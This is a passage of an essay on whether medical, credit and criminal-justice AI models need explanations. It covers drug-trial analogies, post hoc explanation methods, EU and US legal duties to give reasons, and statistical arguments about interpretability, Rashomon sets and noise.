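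Grote's contrast also makes drug trials look slightly better than they are. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to seven criticisms of explainable AI, some of them taken from McCoy and colleagues. They cite a large literature on trials that recruited unrepresentative patients, did not reflect ordinary practice or quickly went out of date. So the difference between drugs and models is one of degree, though probably a large one. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local cameras, laboratories and record-keeping habits.

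Knowing what a model relies on can help people anticipate such shifts. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, discuss an imaginary model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and after a few years those symptoms are less common among those infected. Doctors who knew that the model relied on loss of smell could expect it to become less accurate, while those who knew only its original accuracy would find out only from its mistakes. Regular retesting would also reveal the problem, but only after it had begun.

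Berman Chan objected to the lithium example in 2023 because a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works in the body but does know the reasons for prescribing it. The doctor can decide against it if, for example, hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity took part in the trials. With a black box, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation, so part of the basis for the treatment decision is hidden.

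If the pneumonia patient takes steroids, which weaken the immune system, the doctor may wonder whether the ensemble's estimate of 9% is too low. If the ensemble had no information about medicines, the doctor should probably raise the estimate. If it had that information, raising the estimate might count the steroids twice. The hospital could show which is true by publishing a list of the ensemble's inputs, without explaining how it combines them. But if steroids are on the list, the doctor still cannot tell whether the ensemble gave them a sensible weight. As Chan says, the doctor who prescribes lithium is better off in this respect.

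Ratti and Zuchowski think people who test AI can learn from drug trials but should not simply copy them. They draw on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argued that a drug is therapeutic only at a certain dose and schedule, alongside certain other treatments, in certain patients. Researchers vary these conditions until they find the best balance of benefit and risk, and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. A doctor can then compare a new patient's case with the conditions under which the drug worked.

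Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers compile similar information for each AI system, which they call a "learning ensemble". For the invented pneumonia model, developers would record which hospitals and years the training data came from, how nurses measured breathing rates, and what software the model needs. They would also report the model's sensitivity and specificity, why they preferred that balance of errors, and the model's purpose. If that purpose was to inform admission decisions, a hospital that wanted to use the model to ration intensive-care beds would see that nobody had tested it for that.

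None of this requires anyone to follow the 500 trees. Ratti and Zuchowski give post hoc explanations a supporting role because these can reveal a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. An explanation might show that a model had classified scans by pixels that had nothing to do with the disease. The proposal is still a sketch, and it does not specify how closely a new hospital must resemble the old ones before doctors can rely on the model there.

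### Explanations as a filter before trials

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining "a false dichotomy". They accept that nothing can replace thorough testing, that explanation methods are sometimes wrong, and that explanations generally do not reveal causes. But they argue that how much explanation a system needs depends on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction might need none, while a model that predicts complications might need some so that doctors can judge the reasons behind the risk.

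They also consider the analogy with drugs misguided, because medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. They argue that AI needs more oversight than most interventions because it can spread quickly, treat some groups unfairly and become unreliable when its inputs change. They add that when doctors don't know why a drug works, researchers should try to find out, and that such gaps in knowledge don't justify creating more.

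McCoy and colleagues could agree with much of this, since they said medical AI can do without explanations but did not tell anyone to avoid them. There is a real disagreement over whether explanations could make trials more efficient. Trials are slow and expensive, and most new drugs fail. Cinà and colleagues argue that if explanations showed a model to be clinically implausible, its developers could abandon it before a trial began.

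London had used the same failure rate to argue against relying on plausibility. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, fail there. Researchers usually had some biological reason to expect these drugs to work, so screening for plausibility evidently lets many failures through. Even more might get through without it, but the record gives little reason to trust a similar screen for AI.

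Such a filter can also reject good models. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with simulated patients whose causes of kidney disease they had set in advance. Smoking led to high blood pressure, which caused the disease. Age and diabetes also caused it. Age and kidney disease both made patients more likely to be in hospital, and diabetes led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. The researchers trained a black-box model on 20,000 hospital patients, using data on smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin use, but not diabetes. On 100,000 new patients the model had an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred.

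The researchers then explained the model with SHAP. Insulin had the largest effect on the predictions and smoking the smallest, and older patients received lower risks than younger ones. A kidney specialist might well have rejected the model because of these results, although each of them correctly described the data. Young people in this simulated hospital were often there because of kidney disease, while older people were there for many other reasons. Smoking added little to the predictions once blood pressure was included. Insulin use was a proxy for a diabetes diagnosis, which was not among the model's inputs. Stopping insulin to lower the predicted risk would not help a patient's kidneys and would probably make her ill.

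Carriero and colleagues stress that readable models have the same problem. Regression coefficients and the points in a score also describe associations in the data, and readers can interpret them as causal effects only under special assumptions. The hospital's points score would therefore not prevent this mistake.

Someone who understood the SHAP values could still have used them to identify two possible weaknesses. The model might do badly among a family doctor's patients, who are not in hospital, and its accuracy might fall if doctors changed how they prescribed insulin. Developers could check for both with new data. Using explanations to choose what to test next is safer than using them to reject models without testing.

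*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* appeared in October 2025 in the same journal as McCoy and colleagues' commentary. McCoy and colleagues had argued mainly that doctors can do without explanations, whereas this paper focuses more on the harm explanations can do. People find it hard not to read explanations as accounts of causes. They may then trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believed, or wrongly dismiss one whose explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper argues that trust should rest instead on rigorous validation and on impact studies, which measure how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together. Carriero and colleagues' simulation supports the claim that a good model can have an odd explanation, but it included no doctors, so it cannot show how often they would be misled.

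### From accurate predictions to better care

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard challenged London's argument about harm in 2022. They granted that the comparison with drugs is a powerful reply to anyone who wants to ban opaque systems, but argued that a more accurate model does not necessarily produce healthier patients, because doctors have to interpret its output and may disregard it. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Hatherley and colleagues cited research suggesting that people do this more when the algorithm seems opaque. On their view, a general preference for accurate black boxes could itself become a lethal prejudice.

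In the screening example, a slight aversion to the black box would cancel its advantage. The black box flagged 90 ill people and the readable model 87. If doctors followed up every alarm from the readable model but dismissed one in 30 of the black box's correct alarms, 87 ill people would get further care with either model. If they dismissed one in ten, only 81 would get it with the black box. Showing reasons could also have the opposite effect, because doctors who can see a model's reasons may disagree with them and dismiss correct alarms they would otherwise have accepted.

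Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors sometimes value other things more than accuracy. In one set of interviews about software for pathologists, some participants wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. Someone in the second group may care more about seeing why the software picked an area than about how often it is right. Hatherley and colleagues consider post hoc explanations incomplete and sometimes unfaithful, so their argument mostly supports models that are readable to begin with.

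This objection is weaker against London's practical proposal than against his remark about prejudice. He asked for trials that measure outcomes in patients, which would capture the effects of dismissed alarms. To compare the two screening models, a health service could give some clinics the black box and others the readable model, and see whose patients did better. But hospitals often have to choose before anyone has run such a trial, and without its results, a three-point advantage in sensitivity is weak evidence that patients will benefit.

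Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation is not always enough, even if the model is reliable. Evidence-based medicine asks doctors to combine the best evidence with their own expertise and the patient's wishes. In Holm's example, an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects, but the doctor can't tell her why it predicts that this will work better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a model because it has a good record. But when doctor and patient should decide together, he thinks the patient also needs the reasons.

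This woman needs to know her chances under each treatment, how certain those estimates are, and whether the ranking puts survival ahead of everything else. The model's makers could tell her all of that without making the model interpretable. She would still be unable to judge whether the model had properly accounted for the details of her own case, and its average accuracy for other women would not help her do so.

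Blackman and Veerapen answer arguments like Holm's with a dilemma. If the doctor has other grounds for choosing a treatment, the doctor can explain those to the patient even though the model is a black box. A doctor with no other grounds couldn't assess the model's explanation anyway. This second claim is too strong, because a doctor with no view about the best treatment might still notice that an explanation depends on a wrongly entered tumour size.

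### A divided literature

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and found 34 publications that argued for or against the need for explainable AI in medicine. The publications, from 25 journals over six years, showed neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Opponents of the requirement often followed London in putting tested reliability first, while supporters followed Luciano Floridi, who wanted to add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Counting publications shows how scholars are divided but cannot establish who is right. Because scholars had no common vocabulary, Blackman and Veerapen also had to search for "interpretable" and "explicable".

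Their own conclusion is close to that of McCoy and colleagues. They think that black boxes should not make medical decisions on their own, but that no argument so far shows a need for explanations when a doctor makes the final decision. They complain that many of the arguments they reviewed treat using a black box as though it meant always following its recommendations.

Some writers have likened black-box AI to MRI scanners, which many doctors use without understanding the physics. Blackman and Veerapen reject that analogy because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand it. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence. Doctors follow such guidelines with discretion, and could treat a black box the same way. Blackman and Veerapen also compare AI with diagnoses by exclusion, which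 doctors reach by ruling out everything else.

Neither comparison fits very well. A recommendation based on expert opinion usually comes without good tests but with reasons, so a doctor who disagrees can look for a mistake in the experts' reasoning. In a diagnosis by exclusion, the cause of the illness may be unknown, but the doctor can list each alternative and the test that ruled it out. A validated black box has been well tested but comes without reasons. A doctor who disagrees with it knows how often it has been right about other patients, and has to decide whether this patient is an exception.

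## The argument that complex models in high-stakes use need explanation most

Deciding whether a patient is an exception matters more when a wrong answer could kill. Many writers hold that a good record with other people is not enough in such cases. Even Sarkar, who thought most uses of AI could do without explanation, made an exception for them. The argument, which also covers lending and criminal justice, goes roughly like this:

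1. Errors are costly and often irreversible.
2. The model is too complex for anyone to check by reading it.
3. The person affected is entitled to contest the outcome.
4. Therefore the model's users, and the people it affects, need an explanation of its output.

When errors can do serious harm, a hospital has reason to reduce them, but it might do that by testing more or by choosing a more accurate model that nobody can read. High stakes also make any loss of accuracy more harmful. Nobody can find a complex model's mistakes by reading it, but the hospital can still compare its predictions with what happened to past patients. Only the right to contest a decision directly requires reasons for the individual case. If a lender rejects a woman's application, she can't tell why from hearing that its model is right 92% of the time.

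Secrecy, as well as complexity, can make a result hard to contest. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions. Its owner keeps it secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it if they saw it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a points score with five items, it is about 5%. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes determined who got bail. A defendant in that position needs to see the completed form, and no method for explaining complex models would help if the company refused to show it.

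### Disagreement, blame and scarce livers

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, defend this argument as it applies to software that advises doctors. They argue, among other things, that explanations help to settle disagreements between the doctor and the software. Suppose the ensemble gives a man with pneumonia a 2% risk of death, but his doctor thinks he looks much sicker than that. An explanation might show that his normal temperature lowered the estimate. The doctor knows that the patient takes steroids, which can suppress a fever, and so has good reason to overrule the model.

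Amann and colleagues accept that this works mostly for systematic errors, such as those affecting a group of patients missing from the training data. Random errors, which come from noise in medical records, are much harder to spot. The explanation also has to be faithful to the model. If the ensemble had lowered the man's risk for a reason other than the one given, his doctor would be overruling it on the basis of a false explanation.

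Amann and colleagues also distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a single result. Laboratory tests offer only the general kind of explanation. Chemists know which reactions a blood test relies on, but they can't explain an individual patient's result. Amann and colleagues think a general explanation may be enough for some uses of AI, while riskier uses will need an explanation of each prediction. When they discuss the law, however, they concede that good performance is enough where explanation is impossible. This weakens their case considerably, because the concession would apply most readily to the most opaque models.

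Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, ask who is to blame when a model fails. They imagine that a well-tested model misdiagnoses COVID-19 as a cold, and a patient who needed a ventilator is sent home. In one version, the doctor understood the model's faulty reasoning and went along with it. In the other, the doctor could not see the reasoning. Anyone who blames the doctor more in the first case has to accept that interpretability affects who is responsible.

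But the patient is harmed equally in both versions, so the example doesn't show that interpretability protects patients. It suggests that companies could benefit from offering explanations even if these don't help anyone. The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, exempts much decision-support software from the testing required of medical devices, provided that professionals can "independently review the basis for each recommendation". Yoon and colleagues infer that developers of interpretable models face less scrutiny, while doctors take on more responsibility. This shift is reasonable if doctors can check the model, but if the explanation is unfaithful, they get the blame for missing a fault that it hid.

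Courts have found such cases difficult even with ordinary software. Yoon and colleagues describe a woman who died after her doctor followed a program's advice to prescribe two weight-loss drugs she should not have taken. A court ruled for the doctor and the software company without a full trial because it thought the medical expert knew too little about programming. An appeals court overturned that ruling.

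Fairness is a separate reason to require explanations, because it would apply even if explanations prevented no errors. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accurate predictions help doctors do the most good with scarce resources. But they argue that the procedure for allocating those resources must also be fair, meaning that people can see which factors counted, look for bias and hold someone responsible.

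Their example is liver transplants. Most countries give priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, commonly using a score called MELD that combines three blood tests. Britain uses a system with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. Both are linear, so a doctor can work out how much each variable contributed. Neural networks could match livers to patients more accurately, but they do not show the weight of each variable. If a network ranked a patient lower and she died waiting, nobody could explain the ranking to her family.

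Rueda and colleagues also worry that a network could infer a patient's ethnicity or occupation from other variables even if its developers had left these out. The danger is real, but a linear model can contain such proxies too. The surest way to detect unequal treatment is to compare results between groups, which doesn't require access to the model's workings. This is how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found bias against Black patients in a proprietary algorithm that affected millions of Americans. Yoon and colleagues think the Obermeyer team's work would have been much easier if the team could have seen how the algorithm reached its results.

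The stronger part of the argument from fairness is the claim that someone who loses out is owed a reason. Rueda and colleagues sensibly limit this claim to cases of scarcity. If there are three livers for three suitable patients, nobody goes without, and accuracy can take priority. They also acknowledge surveys in which people preferred accuracy to explanation even for scarce treatments.

Some opponents of compulsory explanation still prefer interpretable models for rationing. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 against making explainability a strict requirement for medical AI. But if a hospital predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would rather it used an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, and would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

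### Three policies from the same premises

People who accept the premises can still disagree about what to do. A hospital could keep its black box model and add post hoc explanations, as Amann and colleagues would allow. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) supports this policy. Like Fleisher, Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's computation. A doctor who can predict how the output would change with the input understands something about the model, and can better decide how much weight to give it. They don't think explanations are enough on their own, and recommend combining them with other information about the system.

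Rudin would refuse the black box if a good interpretable model were available, and proposes two possible laws. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. London's objection that preferring simple models leads to deaths does not apply to this law, because it never requires anyone to accept lower accuracy. But the law would have to define "equally well", and someone would have to build the interpretable model to show that one existed. The weaker law would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems more practical, since it would make them try the alternative and let others judge whether the difference in accuracy justified using a black box.

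Rudin thinks companies will not do this voluntarily, because they make money from secret models and often don't bear the consequences of individual errors. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from a private company's model that showed the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum to publish interpretable models, and admits that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

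Under the remaining policy, the hospital would validate the black box and give reasons for relying on it, without trying to explain each output. Theunissen and Browning (2022) call this an institutional explanation in *Putting explainable AI in context*. The hospital would tell doctors what data the developers used, which patients the system suits, how clinicians helped to design it, and when the next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning compare an accuracy score to a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons.

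An institutional explanation also has to be kept up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted software from the company Epic to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think relying on the software without an independent test was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease, but no longer justified eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

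They also describe a friend of one of the authors who had her cancer removed after gruelling chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round of chemotherapy would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to agree. They could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was best at, what factors it used or when it had last been evaluated. An institutional explanation would have answered most of those questions, but not what in her own records led to the prediction, which is what someone refused a liver transplant would want to know.

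In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued for a stricter rule, under which organisations using algorithms would have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure's reason was that human reasoning is opaque too, but courts, appeals and administrative reviews make people state reasons that others can examine. In medicine, regulators, hospital committees and professional bodies examine the tools, and they can justify using a device without explaining each output. But these checks have gaps. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

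### Whether explanations fail where people want them most

Rudin argues that no post hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful. She also considers one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and if users can't tell which ones, they can't trust the explanation or the model it explains.

That goes too far in one respect, because if an explanation predicts low risk for a patient and the black box predicts high risk, the hospital can compare the two outputs and discard the explanation. Comparing outputs doesn't reveal failures in which both give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin thinks this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Its reporters had fitted a linear model that included race to the scores. COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's links with age and criminal record.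 A defendant who relied on the reporters' model could have challenged the score on the wrong grounds, even if there were good ones.

Babic and colleagues say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a model works. They add that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation. If a system contains several black boxes, investigators looking for the cause of a mistake have to piece together several partial explanations.

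Their objection is most serious for the models that people most want explained. On medical records with a few meaningful features, an interpretable model may do about as well as a black box, so there is little need to explain one. On images and genetic sequences, a black box is more likely to be more accurate, but a simple post hoc approximation is also less likely to fit it. If regulators required reasonably faithful explanations, they might have to ban some of the most accurate models.

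Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also doubt that existing methods can provide what supporters expect for decisions about individual patients. A saliency map of a chest X-ray, for instance, highlights an area but doesn't show how the network used it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this an "interpretability gap". Doctors have to fill it from their own knowledge, and may wrongly assume that the model noticed what they would have.

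There is less direct evidence that explanations get worse as models get more complex. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* reports fidelity of only 30–40% for LIME and SHAP in medical imaging. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and the paper gives no comparable figure for simpler models. It is plausible that a simple approximation will usually fit a more complex model less well. But LIME only has to fit the model's behaviour for inputs close to one patient's, where even a very large network may behave simply.

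Some questions about a black box can be answered without approximating it. A doctor who wants to know what an ensemble would predict if a patient's breathing rate were 24 instead of 34 can change the number and run the ensemble again. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users do this. The result shows exactly what the model would predict, but not how slowing the patient's breathing would affect the patient.

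### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

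The EU's highest court answered part of that question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the assessment, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

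In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

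The ruling does not ban black boxes or guarantee that an interpretable model complies. Even a lender using a short points score would have to explain it in plain words. The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" should make lenders wary of explanations that only imitate a model, although the court did not discuss methods such as LIME. A lender using a black box could meet part of the duty by rerunning an application with, for example, €1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, so such answers are often not enough in high-stakes cases.

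Article 22 applies only if the decision is fully automated, but the court reads that condition broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule probably doesn't cover a doctor who considers a 9% risk along with an examination before deciding, but it might cover a hospital that automatically sent home every patient with a risk below 5%.

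Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it also covers decisions that people make using certain high-risk systems. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring and emergency triage, but not to most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as part of medical devices.

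The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, in a section on remedies, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until the postponed rules apply, and a court may have to settle the point.

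Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, rejected credit applicants in the United States have long been entitled to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be ones that actually affected the decision, even if they seem odd, such as the age of a car, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that these duties apply however complex the lender's model is. It warned that lenders using post hoc explanations must be able to check that they are accurate. The circular was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

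None of these laws exempts a lender from giving reasons if its model is accurate. The rules for medical software put more weight on testing. Amann and colleagues reviewed the US and European rules for medical devices in 2020 and found only vague demands for transparency. The Cures Act's exemption from device regulation doesn't cover software whose recommendations doctors can't review for themselves, but companies can still sell that software if it passes the regulator's review. American doctors can therefore use an opaque model to help diagnose a patient, while a lender with an equally accurate model has to tell a rejected applicant what counted against her.

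## What statistical theory says about the cost of interpretability

A lender that has to give reasons for its decisions could use a model that people can read. Whether doing so would reduce accuracy is partly a mathematical question, which Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assume that someone can label each model in a large set H as interpretable or not, but they don't define interpretability. The interpretable models form a smaller set, H_I, and a team that requires interpretability has to choose from it.

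The labels can depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. If H contains decision trees of any size, H_I might contain only those with at most four questions per patient. If H contains networks that classify X-rays, H_I might contain those whose saliency maps look sensible to a panel of doctors. This is a simplification, because readers may disagree about whether a model is interpretable, and a model's predictions may be interpretable for only some patients. But any consequence of choosing from a smaller set holds for every definition of interpretability that restricts the choice in this way.

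### Approximation error and estimation error

The team doesn't know how often each model would be wrong about new patients. It has only a sample of past ones, and Dziugaite and colleagues assume that it picks the model with the fewest mistakes on that sample. The chosen model's error rate on new patients then has two parts:

error rate = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a different model that happened to fit the sample better.

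Insisting on interpretability can't reduce the approximation error, because the best model in H_I also belongs to H. It often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that could fit the sample by luck. Theorists measure a set's flexibility by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. With m past cases, the estimation error is very likely to be below an upper limit of a constant times √(d/m), ignoring a small term. H_I never has a larger d than H, so its upper limit is never higher. However, a lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error in a particular case.

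Suppose that the best black box a hospital could have would be wrong about 10% of patients, and the best readable model about 12%. With records of 500 patients, the estimation error is 6 percentage points for the black box and 2 for the readable model. If both shrink with the square root of the number of patients, the error rates are:

| Patients in the sample | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
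| 500 | 10% + 6% = 16% | 12% + 2% = 14% |
| 2,000 | 10% + 3% = 13% | 12% + 1% = 13% |
| 50,000 | 10% + 0.6% = 10.6% | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% |

With 500 patients, choosing only among readable models raises accuracy by 2 points. With 2,000 it makes no difference, and with 50,000 it lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. If the best readable model were also wrong about only 10% of patients, readable models would be more accurate at every sample size in the table, though by only 0.4 points at the largest. As the sample grows, the estimation errors shrink, leaving only the gap between the best readable model and the best model overall. A company with millions of records can therefore lose more accuracy from the restriction than a single hospital ward can.

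The readable model's advantage in small samples can also disappear on tasks where almost perfect prediction is possible. If the best model in H makes hardly any mistakes, the limit on estimation error for H can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). Suppose there are 10,000 cases, and d is 100 for H and 25 for H_I. Ignoring constants, the limit for H_I at the usual rate is √(25/10,000), or 5%. The limit for H is 10% at the usual rate but 100/10,000, or 1%, at the faster one. Recognising objects in clear photographs is closer to this situation than predicting deaths from pneumonia.

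### Whether a restriction can improve performance

Blackman and Veerapen deny that requiring explainability can improve performance. They argue that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms and that the best performer may lie outside it, so the requirement has a "non-negative performance cost". They accept that some explainable models may have beaten black boxes that overfitted, or learned chance patterns in their training data. But they think this is only a fact about those particular models and has no bearing on a comparison between whole classes.

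They are right about the best model in each class. But a hospital uses the model it fits to its own data, which may not be the best in its class. With 500 patients, the restriction improves that fitted model by 2 points.

Blackman and Veerapen also point out that developers can control overfitting in other ways. In cross-validation, they repeatedly hold back part of the data and use it to test a model trained on the rest. The readable model would tend to do better in these tests, so the hospital could choose it without any rule. A restriction would not help a team that always knew the best method for its amount of data, but teams have to identify that method from the same limited data. Even if each of the 500 patients served once as a test case, chance would typically shift a measured error rate of 15% by about 1.6 points, nearly as much as the difference the hospital was trying to detect.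 A restriction chosen in advance is a crude safeguard against picking the wrong model, but it can help when data are scarce.

### Why some good models may be simple

When data are plentiful, the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model depends on how far the best such model falls short of the best model overall. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, look for conditions under which this difference must be small. They start from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a small margin, θ, of the lowest.

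Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate the effect with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, had an AUC of 0.789. Logistic regression reached 0.801, and an interpretable model that combines several small risk scores reached 0.806. The models nevertheless relied on different facts about the borrowers. Scrambling an outside agency's risk rating increased the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the interpretable model's by only 1%.

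Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Suppose all models are placed on a map, with similar ones close together, and every point on the map is within a fixed distance of a simple model. The Rashomon set is a region of this map. If four circles with that distance as their radius fit inside the region without overlapping, the region contains at least four simple models, one in each circle. The region therefore contains at least as many simple models as its packing number, which is the largest number of such circles that fit inside it.

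This argument requires a simple model close to every good complex one. If the simple models were all clustered together, the set of good models might contain none of them. The error also has to change smoothly from one model to the next, or the simple models could all perform badly even when the complex models near them perform well. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check for real methods and data.

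They also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a sample of 526 is almost certain to include a good one. If 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models to be equally certain of including one.

Good models were far rarer than that in their experiments on 38 datasets. They estimated the share of all decision trees seven questions deep with an error within 5 percentage points of the best. Even the shares they called large were about one tree in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰. With 20 yes-or-no findings about each patient, there are fewer than a trillion trees three questions deep, and a random sample of that many seven-question trees would almost certainly contain no good ones. So when small trees predict well, it must be for some reason other than luck, most likely because their few questions can be about the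 findings that matter most.

Wherever the share was large, five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, were within about 5 points of one another in accuracy. But the methods also performed alike on some datasets where the share was small. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before looking for a readable model, since similar results are a sign that the search may succeed. They report that their results did not seem to depend on the 5-point margin, but that margin is wide for medicine, larger than the 3-point gap in sensitivity in the earlier screening example.

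### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest that large Rashomon sets are common because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the inputs can't predict. For example, one pneumonia patient may die while another with an identical record recovers.

Their argument begins with the effect of noise on a model's measured error. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model's error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, and the variance of its error on a single patient, p(1 − p) for an error rate of p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Results on the training sample therefore become a poorer guide to results on new patients, and flexible models overfit more. An analyst who notices this through cross-validation will switch to a simpler set of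 models. A larger share of that set will be good, because extra complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. By the packing argument, there may then be good models that are simpler still.

Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this chain. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees. On 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as trees grew deeper or linear models used more features.

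They also proved, for trees with yes-or-no questions, that the share is larger for shallower trees, but the proof needs two main assumptions. One is that some features predict too poorly to produce a good tree on their own. The other is that in every good tree, each leaf (an end point where the tree makes a prediction) gets more cases right than wrong, by at least θ times the size of the whole sample. Semenova and colleagues consider both assumptions typical in practice. But these margins can't add up to more than the whole sample, so if θ is 1%, no tree with more than 100 leaves can meet the second assumption.

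Noise also narrows the gap between models directly. If a readable model was wrong about 12% of patients, randomly reversing a fifth of the outcomes would raise its error rate to 27.2%. Its gap with the better model would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2, which would bring it into the Rashomon set if θ were 1.5 points. This fits another experiment, in which Semenova and colleagues reversed up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and found more good trees, on average, as the noise increased.

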